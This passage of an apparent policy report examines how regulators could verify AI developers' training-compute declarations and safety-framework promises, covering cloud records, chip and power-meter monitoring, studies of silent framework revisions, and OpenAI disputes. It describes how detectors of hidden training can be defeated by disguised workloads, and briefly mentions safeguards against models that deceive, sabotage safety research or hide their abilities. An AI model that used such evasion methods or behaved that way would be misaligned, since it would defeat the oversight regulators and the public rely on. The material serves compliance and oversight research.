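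In Larkfield's case, the cloud company's bill would show about 43 million chip-hours. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation would need only about 6 million. The bill sets an upper limit on the size of the run, since Larkfield could have used some of the time for other work. But Larkfield would have to explain the remaining 37 million chip-hours, and the evidence would come from a company with less reason than Larkfield to understate usage.

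Getting the records may be difficult. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities a right to cloud companies' data, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. Honest developers would lose little by doing this, but any developer with something to hide could decline. If a developer rents from several companies, the regulator needs records from all of them to work out the total compute.

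The records are less useful as a check when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as at Google and Meta, because no outsider can confirm them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing, so that it could not avoid keeping records by claiming to have no customer. The regulator would then have something to inspect. Engineers also create many of these records for routine purposes, long before any dispute, and altering all of them consistently would take effort. The regulator would have to get independent evidence from the electricity supplier or the company that sold the chips.

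Close partnerships cause a milder version of the problem. OpenAI has worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A cloud partner keeps separate accounts but may be reluctant to help a regulator challenge one of its most important customers.

### Looking for undeclared runs

When a developer has declared nothing, the regulator has no figure to check. It can start by listing the companies that had access to enough chips for a reportable run and comparing that list with the notices it has received.

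**Customer identification** covers companies that rent chips from cloud providers. A cloud provider would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of compute, as banks do to prevent money laundering. It could also record the customer's ultimate owner and stated purpose for the chips. If a company had rented enough compute for a run above 10^25 FLOP but filed no notice, the regulator could ask why. President Biden's revoked order would have applied customer identification to foreign customers of American cloud companies, and Heim and colleagues proposed extending it to domestic customers with very large workloads. The EU would need help from other countries to run this kind of scheme, because most of the data centres are outside its territory.

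**Maps of large clusters** cover companies that own their chips. Some of the information is already public, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. A government could add compulsory reports from cluster owners and sales records from chip vendors. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but consider these most appropriate as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent false reporting. Mapping is manageable for now because few organisations have enough hardware for the largest runs.

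A map would show the regulator that Larkfield could have trained a second model, but not whether it did. At 40% utilisation, Larkfield's 20,000 chips would need about 15 days to perform 10^25 operations, so the company could carry out around 25 such runs in a year.

To settle that, Larkfield would have to account for its chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to fit a prohibited run. A regulator would need similar accounts to check a promise about how compute is divided, such as OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its compute to safety research.

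Larkfield would have to account for all but about 4% of its chip time over a year to rule out one hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. It could leave 40% unexplained and still rule out a run of 10^26. A higher threshold therefore makes hidden runs easier to rule out, and it also reduces the number of models a regulator has to examine.

Developers may also be able to spread one run over several smaller data centres, which a map of the largest clusters would miss. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching the world for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so a government could monitor the supply more easily.

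**Whistleblowers** may know both that a run took place and what it was for. An engineer at Larkfield could tell the regulator about the second model. Employees of cloud companies may also notice large workloads. EU law on whistleblowing already covers breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission has its secure inbox. Relying on whistleblowers doesn't require heavy spending on technology, but the regulator has to wait for someone to come forward. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A regulator should not treat an empty inbox as evidence that every run has been declared.

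### Proposals to check inside chips and data centres

All these methods depend on records or people. Some researchers instead want to measure what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in 2023. As Erben and colleagues describe it, chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and governments would monitor the chip supply. Monitoring the supply is essential because regulators can't inspect the logs of chips they don't know about. The complete system doesn't exist, and building it would require cooperation between governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers.

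Much of the later research is about treaties between rival states. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each provide separate evidence of whether a country was following the rules. The approaches cover activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Approach | How it would help check a declaration | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep protected traces of their activity for a verifier to analyse | Some security features, but no complete system for regulators |
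| **Network taps** | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and a verifier compares it with the declared work | Designs |
| **Physical sensors** | Meters measure power or electric current from outside the chips | Laboratory tests on single chips and simulations of data centres |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations | Available now |
| **Staff interviews** | Investigators look for inconsistencies between accounts | Available now if investigators can reach the staff |
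| **National intelligence** | Agencies gather information from people, networks and signals | Available to some governments, outside ordinary regulation |

*Confidential computing* is among the chip features closest to use. It creates a protected area where a chip can process data without outsiders being able to read it, and it can produce evidence of which software ran there. Nvidia's H100 already has it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as needing more research and development before regulators could rely on it for AI training.

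Work on network traffic is also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would give a verifier raw evidence of how the operator used it. The verifier would still have to check whether the evidence matched the declared work. The proposal does not address hidden clusters.

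In 2026, researchers tested several methods of measuring power use. In a large training run, chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Power use is less regular when chips answer users' requests.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran training, answered requests and idled. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work, so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples containing training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

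Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training, which made them vulnerable to disguises missing from those examples. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also measured a chip's current. Kimpson reports that its detector recognised training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar types of model but did worse against some new disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's detector used the chips' own performance data and reached 98%, but its detection rate fell to 43% against one disguise.

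Kimpson's method has a different weakness, since it needs honest recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings omit a permitted activity, the detector raises constant alarms, which the verifier will notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector may later miss hidden training. Running known training as a test exposes some faults of this kind but not all. The experiment also used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, while Larkfield's model has 400 billion and ran on 20,000 chips.

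A meter for a whole site would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it picks up a weaker signal mixed with other activity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated whole-site metering in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises they tried defeated the detector in most five-minute samples, and a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, the same disguise forced the operator to use 93% to 267% more compute for an equally good model.

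Kimpson and colleagues did not use measurements from a real data centre. They also note that the detector responds to a regular cycle of power use and can mistake other regular workloads for training.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would give a regulator only part of the answer. The tests check for training where the operator says there is none. Larkfield openly trains models, so during a declared run a meter would only confirm that training was taking place. If training continued for a month after the declared end date, the regulator would have good reason to ask about a second model. But if Larkfield trained both models at once, the regulator could not tell from the presence of training alone that one was missing from the filings.

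A national regulator may not need all this technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but note that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A regulator with legal power over a company has an easier task than a state trying to monitor a rival government, provided the law gives its inspectors physical access.

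### What a correct total leaves out

Even if the regulator has confirmed Larkfield's total, that figure follows counting rules that leave out some of the work behind a model.

The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. Its guidelines make several exceptions:

- safety tests and other evaluations;
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it;
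- failed experiments in generating data;
- training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer then transfers to a smaller one;
- training separate models that only guide the training, such as a model that scores answers.

The excluded work may still appear on the cloud bill, so a developer can honestly declare much less compute than it was billed for. Under the exception for parent models, a small model can also inherit abilities from a very large run that does not count towards its total.

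**Synthetic data**, which AI models generate for use in training, raises a similar problem. Under the guidelines, a developer has to count the compute used to generate the data unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 go into the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the samples were equally long and both models the same size, generating all 100 would take more than three times as much compute as training once on the chosen 10.

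Erben and colleagues recommended leaving the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data out of the total. They argue that a developer can use the same data to train several models, and that the number of discarded samples varies too much for a standard compute figure per sample to work. One well-known dataset came from 17 models, many of them built by companies that had not disclosed their compute. The objection is reasonable, but excluding this compute would let a developer move a growing share of the work outside the total. A regulator cannot compare two companies' figures until it knows how each treated synthetic data.

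Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to measure. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Generating the attempts can take a lot of compute, and the model-size formula misses some of it if D includes only the tokens used to adjust the parameters. The hardware formula includes all the work on the developer's own chips, but it cannot separate the phases when several processes share the same chips.

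A single total also doesn't show how much compute went into post-training. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. Another developer could use the same total almost entirely on the main training run and produce a model with quite different abilities. Regulators could see the difference if they asked for a separate figure for each phase.

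Training compute mostly excludes **inference**, the computation a model performs when people use it. A regulator might confirm a model's declared training compute in June and find the model noticeably more capable in December, only because the developer now lets it reason for longer.

The total also doesn't show what the computation was for. Larkfield could use 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general assistant or a model for designing cyberattacks, and both formulas would give the same result. Heim and colleagues say that cloud companies cannot currently verify what data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

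### Objections about intrusion and trade secrets

Developers often treat the size of their models and training data as trade secrets, because a competitor could learn from them how the company builds its models. The model-size formula requires both numbers. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer the hardware formula as the main measure, since chip counts and running times usually reveal less. A regulator could ask for the hardware estimate first and request the other inputs only if something looked wrong, but then in most cases it couldn't compare the results of the two formulas. In the EU, providers must document their model's design anyway, and the Commission has a legal duty to protect the confidential information it obtains.

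Cloud companies may object that reporting on customers would damage trust. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme could focus on the few customers with very large workloads and use information that cloud companies mostly already have. They accept the further objection that strict rules in one country could send developers elsewhere, and they consider international adoption essential.

Measurements inside a data centre are more intrusive. A device that copies traffic between chips might expose the model, and a thief could target the device. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data with technology that keeps it confidential, vetting the devices thoroughly and exempting smaller computing projects. These limits are sensible, but some of the technology for confidential analysis is unfinished. A power meter outside the chips would reveal much less about the model, but it would also give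 the regulator less information.

Technical studies cannot settle how much intrusion is acceptable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce international agreements, assesses whether the technology could work but leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever controls it. They are especially cautious about systems that could enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

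## Comparing safety frameworks with later versions and with company reports

The easiest evidence to get about a developer's plan is what the developer has already published. A regulator can compare a safety framework with earlier versions to see whether the promises have changed, and with transparency reports to see whether the company claims to have kept them. Neither comparison requires access to the company's staff or computers.

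### Tracing a promise from one version to the next

For *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the twelve had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting any statement that committed the company to a practice, whether the wording was "must" or only "may".

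Each commitment could stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, move to another document, or appear for the first time. Zhu called a change material if it altered at least one of these:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strong the obligation is, for example if "will" becomes "may";
- what the company discloses, and to whom;
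- what the company must do after a particular result.

Zhu then read the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, to check whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Result | What the company's account contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | The change and its direction | Meta's changelog states that a "high" risk result now means "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release" |
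| **Partially announced** | The commitment or its general type, but not how it changed | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence" |
| **Silent** | Nothing that identifies the change | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

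The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

**Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes**

**Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes**

If Larkfield made ten material changes and announced four fully, three partially and three not at all, its strict rate would be 60% and its lenient rate 30%.

### How much the companies left out

Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were not announced at all. The rate of unannounced changes was therefore 64% on the strict measure, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% on the lenient measure, which excludes them. The other four revisions were by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

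| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

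Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 changes. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and in 75% of these cases they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are included in the total, the share falls to slightly under half. The count gives every commitment the same weight, so it can't show whether the additions made up for the losses.

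Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, not a meaningful difference. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were less clear about what had changed when they weakened a commitment. Zhu does not conclude that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may care most about the new safety measures.

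Before version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, one threshold applied to a model that substantially accelerated AI development, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rate in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 dropped the figure and changed the baseline to "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. A regulator could have checked a measured doubling against the old wording, but would have to argue about whether it met the new one.

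The study's main weakness is its coding. Zhu wrote the rules, used a Claude model for the first round of coding and then reviewed the disputed results. Other Claude models checked the work, but no other person coded the changes independently. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the study. The models' coding largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material. It was less consistent in separating announced changes from partially announced ones, and two of the models matched Zhu's choice among the three categories only about 76% of the time.

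The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate dropped to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments. No similar figure exists for another industry, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high. The individual examples are firmer evidence than the rates because Zhu published the old and new wording, which anyone can check.

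### Giving reasons and listing changes

California requires a company to justify a material modification to its safety framework within 30 days, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement without identifying every commitment it altered.

Suppose Larkfield writes that it has "updated its cyber thresholds to reflect better testing". That may be an honest and sensible reason, but a list of changes would show that Larkfield had raised the score at which it holds back a model, dropped the test during training and made the outside firm's tests optional. A regulator could then check whether the June model would have failed under January's rules.

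Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would do much of this automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 separately and found that the redline marked all five material changes, two of which were unclear from Anthropic's written summaries alone.

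However, a redline doesn't show which edits matter. Six of the fifteen edited passages in the 3.1 redline were only editorial, and a reader could not tell from the redline whether two of the material changes made the policy stricter or looser. A company could also bury an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones, so regulators would benefit from both a redline and a list.

Saving one copy of each numbered version is not enough, because Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its framework, which then no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties. The framework's changelog describes the changes, but the public can't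 check it against the originals.

### Scoring what the frameworks contain

Comparing versions shows whether a framework has changed, but the original may not have been good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Scores for each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with firm wording scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider".

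Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

The scores are low partly because the standard comes from other industries, which have had decades to develop their methods. The ranking also depends on which practices the assessors include. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety practices, had put Google DeepMind well ahead.

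The findings on audit bear directly on checking. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Outside audit was more common but often narrow:

- G42 scored 90% for committing to yearly external audits of compliance with its framework.
- Anthropic scored 75% for reviews about once a year, which cover whether it followed its procedures but leave out whether the results were good.
- OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks of its security and safeguards, without an audit of whether it follows the framework as a whole.

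None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression. A regulator who relies on a company's summary of an outside test may therefore be reading a version the company was free to edit.

### Scoring whether companies kept voluntary pledges

Other researchers have tried to score companies' conduct. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled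 the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for weight protection, 17% and 22.9%, but it also reports that eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, which rules out 22.9%.

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. Some also had good reason to keep security details private. High scores could be misleading too. Labelling of AI-generated content averaged 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting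 some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step because the pledge did not define how much protection was enough.

In the 2024 Seoul commitments, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. This promise is much easier to check because an outsider can search the web for the document. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. Stelling and colleagues name only six companies without a framework, but they count twelve that published one, which leaves eight of the twenty.

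### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its safety measures did not keep up with a model's abilities. Zhu found that version 2.0 had already replaced this with a promise to use interim measures to reduce the risk promptly, a change the company did not mention in its account. In version 2.2, the company still promised to pause training a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place.

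Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It announced this change openly, though the same account left many other changes unclear.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
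- **Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest level of protection for model weights was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act too.

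Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made a similar point to TIME.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The company will report on whether it meets the Roadmap's goals, but describes them as "not hard commitments".

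Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have attracted public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding similar reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

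Even so, the two researchers came to view the policy more favourably after studying it closely. They pointed out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. From version 2.0, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

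The revision makes one of Anthropic's commitments harder for a regulator to check and adds others that are easier. A regulator could have tested the old commitment by asking whether training continued before the required security was in place, but now it would have to establish what Anthropic believed about its competitors' unreleased models. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report appeared on time, and Anthropic has said it will keep old Roadmaps online, so readers can see if it lowers a goal. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and addresses its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a regulator would first have to decide which document's promises it can enforce.

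### Whether binding plans encourage vague ones

California can penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks, so companies may promise less in them. Larkfield, for example, could change its framework to say only that an outside firm "may" repeat its tests.

The evidence that this has happened is weak so far. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions made before California's law took effect, compared with 72% in later revisions. The comparison covers only twelve revisions, and companies could have changed their wording earlier because they expected the law. In June 2026 xAI replaced a numerical limit on its model's dishonesty in a test with a general reference to acceptance criteria, whereas Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

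Vague wording was also common when commitments weren't binding. The White House pledges carried no penalties, yet Wang and colleagues found some of them too broad to score with confidence. Stelling and colleagues document that xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in August 2025, before California's law applied. Legal liability may add to the problem, but companies had other reasons to avoid firm commitments.

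The main defence of flexible plans is that the science changes quickly, and Anthropic's trouble with its biology thresholds is an example. A rigid threshold can also distort a company's judgement. If crossing it would force an expensive pause, the company has a reason to decide that the model has not quite crossed it. Flexible wording reduces that pressure because admitting a danger has milder consequences for the company.

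This defence works better for technical commitments than for governance. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a very capable model is under control, so a company can reasonably leave open how it will do so. But banks and nuclear operators have used risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades. If immature science were the main obstacle, the frameworks should be much stronger on governance than on technical matters. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 20% for governance, about the same as for the technical subjects, although a company that adopted the best existing governance commitments would have scored 75%.

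A regulator could therefore ask for precise commitments about who makes a decision, when tests take place and which records the company keeps, while letting the company revise the tests and thresholds as long as it lists each revision. Larkfield could then replace a poor cyber test in May but would still have to test the model before releasing it in June.

### Whether the described practice took place

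A regulator can also check a company's transparency report for each step promised in its safety framework. Sometimes the report is missing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a form of transparency report, even though the company had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Other reports appear not to match the framework, as in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which the next section covers.

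If a company's report matches its framework, the regulator knows only that the company claims to have kept its promise. Homewood and colleagues write that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all. A company with careful staff and a short framework can score worse than one that publishes detailed promises and ignores them, and an outsider with only the documents can't tell which company is careful.

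Larkfield might state in its transparency report that an outside firm repeated its cyber tests, as its framework promised, and got the same result. But the report may not show whether the firm tested the released model or an earlier one, how much time it had, or whether Larkfield passed on everything the firm found. The regulator would need the firm's records and Larkfield's test logs to find out.

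## Disputed cases and incidents

The three best-documented disputes over developers' plans so far all involve OpenAI. One is about a promise on compute, and two are about safety frameworks. The most serious began when OpenAI's models attacked another business.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", its name for keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company would dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. This commitment is probably the clearest compute plan a leading developer has made public.

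Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it had never come close to receiving 20%. Kahn's anonymous sources may have had grievances, but Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name.

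Kahn also reported that OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the share. The wording of the pledge left the timing open too. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chip-years by July 2023 (a chip-year is one chip running for a year), the pledge would come to 20,000 chip-years, or 5,000 a year if spread evenly. But OpenAI could also have given the team 1,000 in the first year and the rest later. So in May 2024, a critic could have shown that the team was getting very little compute, but not that OpenAI had broken its promise.

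"Secured" in OpenAI's pledge might mean only the chips the company could already use, or it might include those it had ordered. "To date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so if OpenAI's supply of compute later grew fivefold, the pledged share would fall from 20% of the total to 4%.

In the summer of 2024, after several US senators had asked about the pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the promise OpenAI had made a year earlier. Safety efforts across a company could include testing products and blocking harmful requests as well as superalignment research, so OpenAI could keep this version of the promise without giving superalignment researchers anything close to 20%.

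No law required OpenAI to make the pledge or report on it, and nobody has settled whether the company kept it. To find out, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much chip time each project used and which projects counted. Most of that information is in OpenAI's own records. Unless the company releases them, outsiders will be no better able to judge the pledge when its four years end in July 2027.

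### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for safeguards at this level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

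OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the "High" cyber rating alone was enough to require the safeguards, regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI would then have violated its framework even if the model turned out to be harmless.

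If OpenAI's reading is correct, a regulator would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but nobody has defined the threshold precisely, so a high benchmark ranking does not prove that a model has crossed it.

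OpenAI's reading makes the commitment harder to check. A regulator can confirm a "High" rating by reading the system card, but to confirm a lack of autonomy it must judge tests that the company chose.

OpenAI published its clarification with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release. The timing does not prove that OpenAI invented the explanation to suit the model, since its staff may always have understood the rule that way. Emails or meeting notes from before the cyber tests could show how they read it then.

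California's rules on modifying a framework would probably apply if OpenAI had narrowed the safeguard rule, but not if it had only explained what the rule already meant. A regulator could not tell from the explanation alone which had happened.

The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public decision has settled the dispute, so other developers still do not know how the state would interpret an ambiguous commitment. Regulators could avoid some of these disputes by requiring a developer to decide what a safeguard rule means before testing the model, when the developer does not yet know which interpretation would be convenient.

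### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) identifies the framework as the document that SB 53 requires.

According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

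OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project pointed out that the company had not published a tier for any of them, and counted three violations of California's law. Forlini reports that the system cards contain no sections matching the four categories and do not mention the tiers.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how those practices correspond to regulatory requirements.

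Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by searching the system cards, so the factual claim is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. What it shows about OpenAI's conduct depends on what happened inside the company:

- **OpenAI may never have assigned the tiers.** It would then have failed to carry out a step that, on Forlini's account, it had promised to take.
- **It may have assigned them without publishing them.** The question would then be whether the framework, or California's rules on transparency reports, required it to publish them.
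- **It may have treated its older ratings as equivalent.** It would have to show which rating corresponds to which tier, and do so for every category.

The last explanation is most plausible for cyber offence. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said that the model, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A missing cyber tier may have made little practical difference if OpenAI was already applying its strictest safeguards.

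It works worst for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for that risk. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the Fortune report, adds that the material published with Astra discusses human control and describes a system for detecting misbehaviour in real time. The Midas Project objects that readers do not know Astra's tier, so they cannot tell whether these safeguards are the ones OpenAI promised for it.

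OpenAI may have given the missing information to European regulators. The framework uses the EU's term "systemic risk" in its headings, and OpenAI must give the AI Office model reports under the Code of Practice. If it included the tiers in those reports, European officials, but not Californians, could check them. No public evidence shows whether it did.

A regulator could settle much of the dispute by asking for the tier decisions on all three models and the dates staff made them. Records written after the Midas Project's complaint would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI had followed its process.

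### What OpenAI said about isolated testing

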